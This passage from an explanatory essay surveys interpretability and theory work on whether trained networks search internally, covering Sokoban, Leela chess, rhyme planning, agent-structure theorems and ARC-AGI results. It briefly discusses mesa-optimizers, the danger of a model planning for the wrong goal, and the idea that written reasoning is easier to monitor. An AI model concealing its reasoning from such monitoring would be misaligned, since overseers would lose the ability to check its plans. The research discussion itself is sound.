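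*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in four general language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers first looked for the parts of each model that do arithmetic, using short problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers up to about 1,000. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the remaining parts kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

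The researchers then classified 91% of those neurons as heuristics. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. If another neuron favored answers that end in 8, the two together would narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and a few more heuristics could pick out 158.

The 91% figure is generous because a neuron qualified if about 60% of the problems that activated it most fit one of the researchers' categories. Experiments that removed neurons give better evidence. Removing every neuron in a category lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. In Pythia, a model whose developers published many stages of its training, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers tested.

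So these models had learned neither a table of answers nor the carrying rule from Levesque's Book B. Carrying would have been awkward for them because they process each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, not as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process digits separately might work differently. There are also only about 500,000 sums with answers up to 1,000, and the training data may have included many of them, so the Othello result is better evidence about new cases.

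Search would hardly help with either task. A move's legality and the answer to a subtraction follow directly from the input, so there are no plans to compare.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a world model or a tree search. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

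Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, summarize why Guez and colleagues thought the network was planning. It learned from relatively little data and generalized to levels with different numbers of boxes. Its solve rate also rose by 4.7% when it received the first position ten times, which gave it extra computation. This behavior suggests planning, but a large set of heuristics that needs several passes to settle on an answer might behave the same way.

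Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. For each square, their probes read off the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

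The researchers then edited the arrows. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" along the short path and an arrow at the start of the long one. The network then solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long path, depending on which layer they edited. Editing the route of a box in the same way worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Adding random patterns of similar strength worked in at most 34%.

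They also made the player stand still for five turns, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the plan that the probes read predicted the network's later actions more and more accurately. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in individual levels. In one, the network seems to plan an obvious route for a box, then abandon it for a longer one because the first is blocked. Other examples show it planning in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appear during play.

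Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the revision works. The network's memory contains grids with one number per square, and in some grids a high number means "push a box right from here". Learned connections extend these planned pushes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which the same connections carry back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps, and another route can then replace them.

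If two routes leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left. In a test on a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, but only one remained within two moves. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both routes active.

This fits the narrow definition of search, since the network generates several routes, drops bad ones and keeps a good one. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, but a mesa-optimizer has to represent its objective internally. The numbers in the grids resemble a measure of how good each push is, but they don't reflect the length of a route, even though training penalized every step. The network tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. So at least part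 of its objective is built into how the search runs and isn't used to score routes.

### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

Leela's network chooses a move in one forward pass, so it has much less opportunity to revise a plan. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied it on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. They number both players' moves in order, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's.

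The network represents each square of the board separately, so the researchers could alter one square at a time. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly so that the right move no longer worked well. They then copied the network's activity on one square from the changed position into the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

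One attention weight in the network passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero reduced the probability the network gave the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

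Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles in which the network was about evenly split between two first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network favor the other, which looks like a comparison of two plans. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. But Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

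Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in some earlier layer but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead in these puzzles were much the same as in solved ones. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to play a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of who was winning favored the right move over the one it chose.

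Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe moves was responsible. When they altered the network's activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. The preference must help in most positions, because the last layer, where much of the overriding happens, raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. Leela's moves seem to depend on both look-ahead and heuristics that can outweigh it.

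### Rhymes and articles in language models

A rhyming couplet is a simple test of planning in a language model, which writes one word at a time. The model can choose the rhyme at the end of the line, or choose it in advance and write towards it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes the best-known evidence for planning, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept, and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. In a test on 25 poems, activating the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only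 about half of the poems they examined.

Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Activating a rhyme word at the line break usually made the model start the line with that word but had no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin then copied all the activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied.

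In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to write the word and to write earlier text that leads up to it. In their simplest test, the model continues a sentence like "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Turning off the features for the coming noun made models choose "an" less often, and strengthening those features made models that had failed choose it more often.

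Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without interference, the largest rhymed about 60% of the time. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, but the changed words didn't prepare for the new rhyme. Under the same intervention, a model was equally likely to finish with the new rhyme whether it was given the original line or the altered one, each without its last word. They found only a few cases of preparation, mostly for short phrases such as "in the night".

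*What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen's results may explain the apparent conflict with the other two studies, because the earlier words can change without leading into the rhyme any better.

These models are small or old by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so today's best models may well plan more than these do within a forward pass.

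### How far this is from general-purpose search

None of these experiments found more than two complete plans or words in competition:

| Network | Most alternatives shown to compete | What experimenters redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Two routes for a box | The route of the player or a box |
| Leela's network | Two lines of play | How much it favors safe moves |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two rhyme words, both active at once | The word that ends the line |
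| Qwen-3 models | No comparison shown | The rhyme, and the choice between "a" and "an" |

These counts are minimums, because the experimenters built or chose cases with two clear alternatives. Bush and colleagues saw the Sokoban network extend many pieces of a plan at once, so it may consider more routes than anyone has counted. Still, two is far fewer than the thousands of positions in a tree search.

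None of the interventions gave a network a new kind of goal. The Sokoban network comes closest to being retargetable. It takes the positions of the targets as input and plans toward them wherever they are, as A* does with a destination on a map. Its search can also extend beyond the 10-by-10 boards it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4. But its paths start at boxes and targets, and the input has no way to specify a different goal, such as keeping the boxes apart. Leela's network has no input for a goal, so an experimenter can only adjust its preferences by changing its internals.

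Language models work in many domains, but the planning found in them so far is divided among separate mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 uses different circuits to plan articles and couplets. They think a model learns to plan for a particular task when that task is common or important enough in training, which produces "piecemeal planning abilities". This supports MacDermott's picture of many learned habits more than Wentworth's of one reusable search, at least for models of this size working without a chain of thought.

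The Sokoban and Leela results show that training can produce search-like processes nobody designed, which was only a conjecture when Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019. They support step 6 of the argument in single domains where looking ahead helps. The Sokoban network's design was also suited to search, since its memory is a grid that matches the board and it runs the same layers repeatedly. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without this recurrence, so the design may be helpful but not essential.

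### Why the evidence is hard to read

Researchers can find simple rules more easily than algorithms spread across a network. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is easy to recognize on a chart. If 500 neurons each did a small part of a comparison between plans, a researcher studying them one at a time might see only noise. Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories of heuristic by looking for patterns in neurons that made sense to people, and they acknowledge that this could bias the result. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 grids.

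The choice of examples can also bias results toward finding search. Jenner and colleagues deliberately picked puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it can miss information in another format. Jacopin's method identifies features by the words they directly promote, so it could also miss a plan in some other form. Copying the whole activity at the line break avoids this problem.

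A successful probe can also mislead. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its next ten outputs, even though the model needs no plan to produce them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes detecting information compatible with planning, which a probe can do, from finding where changing that information changes what the model writes. In Sokoban, probes for the player's movement picked up grids that only correlate with the plan. Interventions based on those probes succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% for interventions on the grids that Taufeeque and colleagues identified.

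Finally, a search can itself consist of heuristics. Each connection in the Sokoban network applies a simple local rule, such as "if a box will move right from here, it will probably move right from the next square too". A researcher who examined only these rules could have reported a bag of heuristics and missed the search, which is visible only in how the rules extend, erase and choose between whole routes.

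A commenter on the Othello study pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves uses a few nested loops, but the processor running it carries out a long series of local checks. If a transformer did all those checks at once, they would look like unrelated rules, even though a short program could generate them all. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later study of the same network, describes its rules with a single template that specifies a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc that ends the line. So a long list of local rules doesn't rule out a compact algorithm, or even a search. To decide whether a network searches, a researcher has to find out whether alternatives compete inside it and whether the outcome changes what it does, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with two routes for one box.

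## What broad competence has been proved to require

Researchers can examine only one network at a time, and what they find may not hold for the next. A proof of what a system must contain, given what it can do, could cover every capable system at once. The best theorem of this kind so far shows that broad competence requires knowledge of the consequences of actions, but nobody has proved that it requires search.

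### The agent structure problem

In 2019 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. In *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail, which studies the mathematics of agents, describes the idea that it probably does as a "pre-formal conjecture".

Wentworth gave his version of the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022). He wants a proof that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof.

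Wentworth uses his broad definition of search but requires the search process to be a separate part of the system, with which the rest of the system interacts only by passing in a goal and getting back a plan. A theorem showing only that a system behaves as if it searched would not count. Neither would one that assumes an environment with no hidden information, because the real world has plenty. He would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof would have to rule out all such frameworks.

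*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) outlines a plan for proving a theorem about a class of policies and a class of environments. Each policy runs in every environment and gets an overall score, and policies that score below a threshold are eliminated. Altair hopes to show that all the remaining policies have a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to pick the best outcome.

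A giant lookup table could also survive, so Altair caps the length of a policy's description. A table that covers long runs would exceed the cap. Since no ten-line program will do well in a rich class of environments, Altair never sets the cap below the length of an ideal agent.

The cap doesn't rule out short rules. For example, the short rule "follow the left wall" always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. Altair addresses this by making the environments so diverse that simple rules like this fail in some of them. But defenders and critics of the search claim disagree about whether a compact set of heuristics can do well in a rich world, so a theorem that assumed the answer in its choice of environments would not settle their disagreement.

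Altair wants to prove that policies must have more agent structure as they run for longer, as the threshold approaches the best possible score, and as the cap is lowered. Most of the terms, including "agent structure", don't have exact definitions yet, so this is neither a theorem nor a conjecture. Altair suspects that some version is true but would find a disproof "equally exciting". Dovetail sees a practical benefit in a disproof, because if systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, developers could build useful systems that are less dangerous.

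### Flint's counterexamples

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a planner that has no separate world model. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several possible models of the world at random.
2. Score each model on how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with more weight on the models that scored well.

In the long run, this planner reaches the same plan as an agent that first settles on a model and then plans with it. But inspecting its memory wouldn't reveal its overall view of the world. Flint concluded that the best agents don't need cleanly separated parts. Mixing modeling and planning generally takes more computation, however, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep the two separate.

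This is a good objection to Wentworth's condition that the parts be separate, but it counts only weakly against the idea that capable systems search, because Flint's planner still improves its plan by checking it against predictions.

Flint also suggested two systems that steer the world without planning: a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a script that waits 24 hours and then takes over computers across the internet. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that neither does this robustly, because people become immune to the virus and somebody fixes the security hole, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another hole.

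Jermyn had more trouble with the example of a species that spreads to new places and changes them. Natural selection makes this process fairly robust, though slow, and it is unclear where its world model or planning would be. Flint compared it to a computer that builds robots and each day makes more of the kinds that did best. The computer could speed this up by learning to predict how well a design will do and searching for designs with good predictions. It would then clearly have a world model and a planner, but they would only speed up a process that had neither in any clear form. The example suggests that steering the world may require search only when it has to be done quickly.

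Wentworth agreed that one counterexample could be enough in principle, but said he wouldn't be surprised if it only showed that the problem statement was missing something. The statement he had quoted was in fact missing the word "robustly" until Thane Ruthenis pointed this out. Ruthenis had in mind a thermostat that could hold a room's temperature even while a hostile civilization tried to cool it.

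### A first theorem about structure

Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) proves a modest result about the structure of policies. Each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time and takes the action attached to the state it ends in. The environment keeps growing and bringing new tasks, and one policy is more robust than another if its total number of successes grows faster.

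For example, suppose an environment of size $N$ contains $N^2$ tasks, and a policy that always takes the same action succeeds at $N$ of them. Cross assumes that a lookup table takes one default action whenever it has no entry. A table with a million rows can then succeed at no more than a million tasks beyond the $N$ its default action achieves. When $N$ is a million, the table succeeds at no more than two million of the trillion tasks, and this fraction shrinks as $N$ grows, so a policy that keeps succeeding at half the tasks can't be such a table.

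Cross proved that if a policy's number of successes grows faster than that of every single-action policy, its automaton contains at least two loops. Such a policy must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs, and an automaton with finitely many states can do that only by revisiting states.

This rules out tables without a cap on length, but little else. A machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 also has loops, but it doesn't plan. Cross says that loops are far from enough to make a policy an agent.

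### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows more about what competence requires, though it concerns world models and not search. It applies to an agent of any design, provided that the agent and its environment meet these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
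- The agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 60%, the agent succeeds at least 54% of the time.
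- The agent doesn't randomize.

Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who only gives the agent goals and watches what it chooses can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the right side is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, so the estimate is off by at most about 0.075.

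The proof gets the estimate by making the agent bet. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on half of all pushes. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the left button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most $k$ times.
- Press the right button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The button counts as one subgoal and each of the 50 pushes as two, for a total of 101 subgoals. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. It should press the right-hand button if $k$ is 10 and the left-hand button if $k$ is 40. The experimenter raises $k$ from 0 to 50 and notes where the robot switches. A perfect robot switches at 25, and dividing 25 by 50 gives the correct probability, 0.5.

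A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ also has to switch at 25. At $k = 24$, the left button has a 44% chance of success and the right button 56%, and 44 is less than nine tenths of 56. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which gives estimates from 0.46 to 0.54. The formula allows larger errors than these because it uses an inequality that holds for any distribution. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

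The largest error that the formula allows at $P = 0.5$ depends heavily on the length of the goals:

| Longest goals ($n$) | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must have learned the environment well. It may still have learned little about rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the formula with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times the true probability.

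The result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals, which they must achieve right after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even roughly, and even if every choice is perfect. The agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It makes the same choice whether its two options work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%.

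Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. The world models they extracted still had low average errors, and the errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's requirement of competence at every goal therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

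### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) dropped two of the conditions. The agent may randomize, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would always get at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker than before, and for the sticky door, with the same $n$ and $\delta$, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

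The theorem also covers environments that hide their state from the agent, even ones in which every state looks the same. An agent in such a world could never tell where it was, but its choices would still reveal what each action does. Cifuentes explains that this works because the test goals have no deadline. The agent only has to decide which bet is more likely to win. After that first choice, it can move at random and will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires.

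The test goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if goals rewarded speed.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) objects that the original theorem requires competence at every goal and excludes randomized policies, which are common in modern reinforcement learning. Nayebi requires good performance only on average. Suppose one bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet one time in ten wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than if it always picked the better one. A limit on the average loss therefore limits how often the agent can pick the worse bet.

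For environments with hidden states, Nayebi tests an agent by having it bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. If two histories call for clearly different bets, an agent that bets well must keep them apart in its memory. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion for environments that an experimenter can restart. An agent that is optimal on enough goals in such an environment must implicitly contain a model that predicts its observations.

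### The gap between a world model and search

All of these theorems show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. They don't show that the agent consults a model when it acts, or uses one to compare plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. Their paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but its other title, which has "contain" instead of "need", describes the proof better.

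An agent could do perfectly on every goal that the proof uses just by looking up stored answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and each takes 51 bets, one for every $k$ from 0 to 50. The agent could store the right button for all 102,000 bets in about 13 kilobytes. It would also need 400 stored directions for what to do in each state to get to any other. An experimenter could extract an accurate world model from this agent, even though it never makes a prediction or compares two plans.

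The theorem's conditions also include goals that the proof doesn't use, and there are too many of these for any table to cover. The same environment has more than $10^{600}$ goals that offer a choice between two sequences of ten subgoals. Like the earlier counting argument, this rules out tables but not compact rules.

Cross observes that Richens and colleagues treat the policy as a black box. Their theorem falls short of what Wentworth had asked for three years earlier because it does not address separate parts inside the agent and assumes an environment with no hidden information. The extensions to hidden states remove only the assumption about hidden information.

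The theorem also covers only one kind of novelty, a new goal in a familiar environment. If the sticky door got stickier, the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about the robot. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem by two of them, which shows that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned which parts of it influence which others. The researchers conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

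The theorems still support part of the argument for search. Rohin Shah had objected that search helps a system in new situations only if the system can tell what its options would lead to. A general agent must have learned this for its own environment, so it has, in some form, one thing that search needs. That knowledge may not be in a form the agent can use, because an experimenter needs 102,000 questions to extract the model and the agent may never do that work for itself.

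None of the world-model theorems limits the agent's memory or running time, so they apply to an impossibly large lookup table as well as to a planner. A proof that feasible agents must search would need such limits. It would also have to rule out every fast method that finds good plans without comparing candidates, including methods nobody has thought of. Complexity theorists haven't ruled out such methods even for the puzzle of the 300 Facebook friends.

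## Where reasoning models do their searching

Nobody has proved that capable systems must search, but researchers can study what the most capable ones do. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems, whose answers could not have been stored in them beforehand. Whether these successes support the claim that solving new problems requires internal general-purpose search depends on whether the systems searched and, if so, where.

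Suppose someone asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 391. The model might answer 17 × 23 in a single forward pass, perhaps after comparing a few candidates internally. It might instead write a chain of thought in which it tries 7, 11 and 13, rejects each one, and stops at 17. Or an external program could ask the model for an answer a hundred times, multiply each pair, and return the first pair that gives 391.

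Search can happen within one forward pass, across a written chain of thought, or in an external program that samples, checks and selects answers. Researchers have found only small amounts of search within a forward pass, such as the two competing lines of play in Leela's chess network. A chain of thought allows far more, and an external program can keep searching for as long as computing power is available.

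### What "internal" includes

On the strictest reading, a system searches internally only if it compares candidates within a forward pass. Written search would then count against the claim that solving new problems requires internal search, since a model that needs to write down its candidates presumably can't compare enough of them without doing so.

A looser reading counts any search that training produced. Hubinger and colleagues were asking about search that nobody designed, and a chain of thought can qualify because developers reward right answers and the model learns when to try a case, check it and go back. This reading also fits the safety concern, since a good plan for the wrong goal is just as dangerous when the model writes it down. Written search is easier to monitor, though, as long as people can see the text and it reflects what the model is doing.

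A loop that programmers wrap around a model doesn't count as internal search under either reading, and neither does AlphaZero's tree search. But today's models can also write a search program and run it. No person designed that search or chose what it would look for, although ordinary code compares the candidates. It seems reasonable to count this as search that training produced, even though it happens outside the network.

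### Chollet's version of the argument

The AI researcher François Chollet has made a similar argument since 2019. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. In later writing he compared a language model to a huge store of small programs. The system can handle a familiar task by fetching one of them, but for a new task it has to put together a new program at runtime.

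This covers the first three steps of the argument for search but is less strict about the fourth. Chollet thinks a system can handle a new task by searching through combinations of programs, guided by learned intuition, or by adjusting its own parameters to the task.

He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by dropping each shape until it hits an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, the solver can't rely on memorized answers.

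Models that answered directly did badly for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought first, scored 75.7% with six sampled answers per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Taking about 170 times as many samples added only 12 points, so most of the improvement came with the written reasoning. Chollet guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, though he couldn't see how it worked.

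In a 2024 experiment, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same design on the same puzzles. One wrote a program for the rule, and the other produced the answer grid directly. The networks solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a rule needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, while direct answers worked better when the rule depended on a loose visual impression. Combining the two networks worked best.

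Programs have an advantage because a computer can run them on the example grids and throw out those that fail. Direct answers can't be checked this way. If a network writes a correct program only 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts is correct is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. Still, the direct network solved new puzzles that the program-writing network couldn't, so solving a puzzle with a new rule doesn't always require comparing candidates.

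Some small networks adapt by changing their parameters. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. Its training data included the example grids of the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, which trains on only the puzzle it is trying to solve and gets 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. In both cases gradient descent does search at runtime, but over parameter settings, and people wrote the search procedure.

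Search can also solve some puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that evolves candidate rules and keeps those that describe the grids most compactly. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide its search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

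### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, each task is a small game with no instructions. The player sees a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the player uses compared with people who are new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

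Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows a model each position and carries out its moves. The standard harness passes on only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The alternative also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The standard scores in the last column come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best result | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
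|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Results from the earlier GPT-6 Astra show that reasoning and memory can substitute for each other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, but over 98% at both settings when it kept its reasoning from previous moves. A model that loses its reasoning after each move apparently has to work much of it out again.

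Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it can't have relied on much trial and error in the games themselves. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra seems to have built a world model in text at runtime, but these observations don't show how many plans it compared before it moved.

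Zeng and colleagues had obtained a similar result two months earlier by putting the procedure outside the model. Their harness, Schema, has a model decide which parts of the picture are objects and write the game's rules as a program. The harness tests the program against everything seen so far and has the model use it to plan. When an observation contradicts the program, the model revises it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same parameters. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated because games that scored below 80 got another run at higher reasoning effort, and the better score counted.

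Better memory explains part of such gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled just from having the harness keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Adding more machinery does not always help, either. One of the winning entries that ARC Prize (2026) described at the midpoint of its competition scored best with all its extra machinery switched off.

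When OpenAI complained about its model's score, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, Schema is outside help and preserved reasoning is part of the system under test.

The machinery remained important in the competition itself, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had independent agents write and test programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, after which another agent inspected their solutions and revised the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent kept files of confirmed rules and of hypotheses it had ruled out, so it was searching, in the narrow sense, over explanations of the game as well as over moves. The system scored 87.22% on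 the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

On these tasks, systems that work through a problem at runtime do far better than those that answer directly. The cycle of proposing, checking and revising can run in outside code or, increasingly, in the model's own reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) calls such cycles "refinement loops" and claims that "refinement is intelligence", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

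### How Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis

ARC puzzles have known answers, and people can solve them. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It concerns how far the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, can stray from a standard estimate, $\mathrm{li}(x)$. One equivalent form says that for every $x$ of at least 2,657,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

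where the $\pi$ on the right is the usual constant. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is 130. The hypothesis allows an error of up to about 550.

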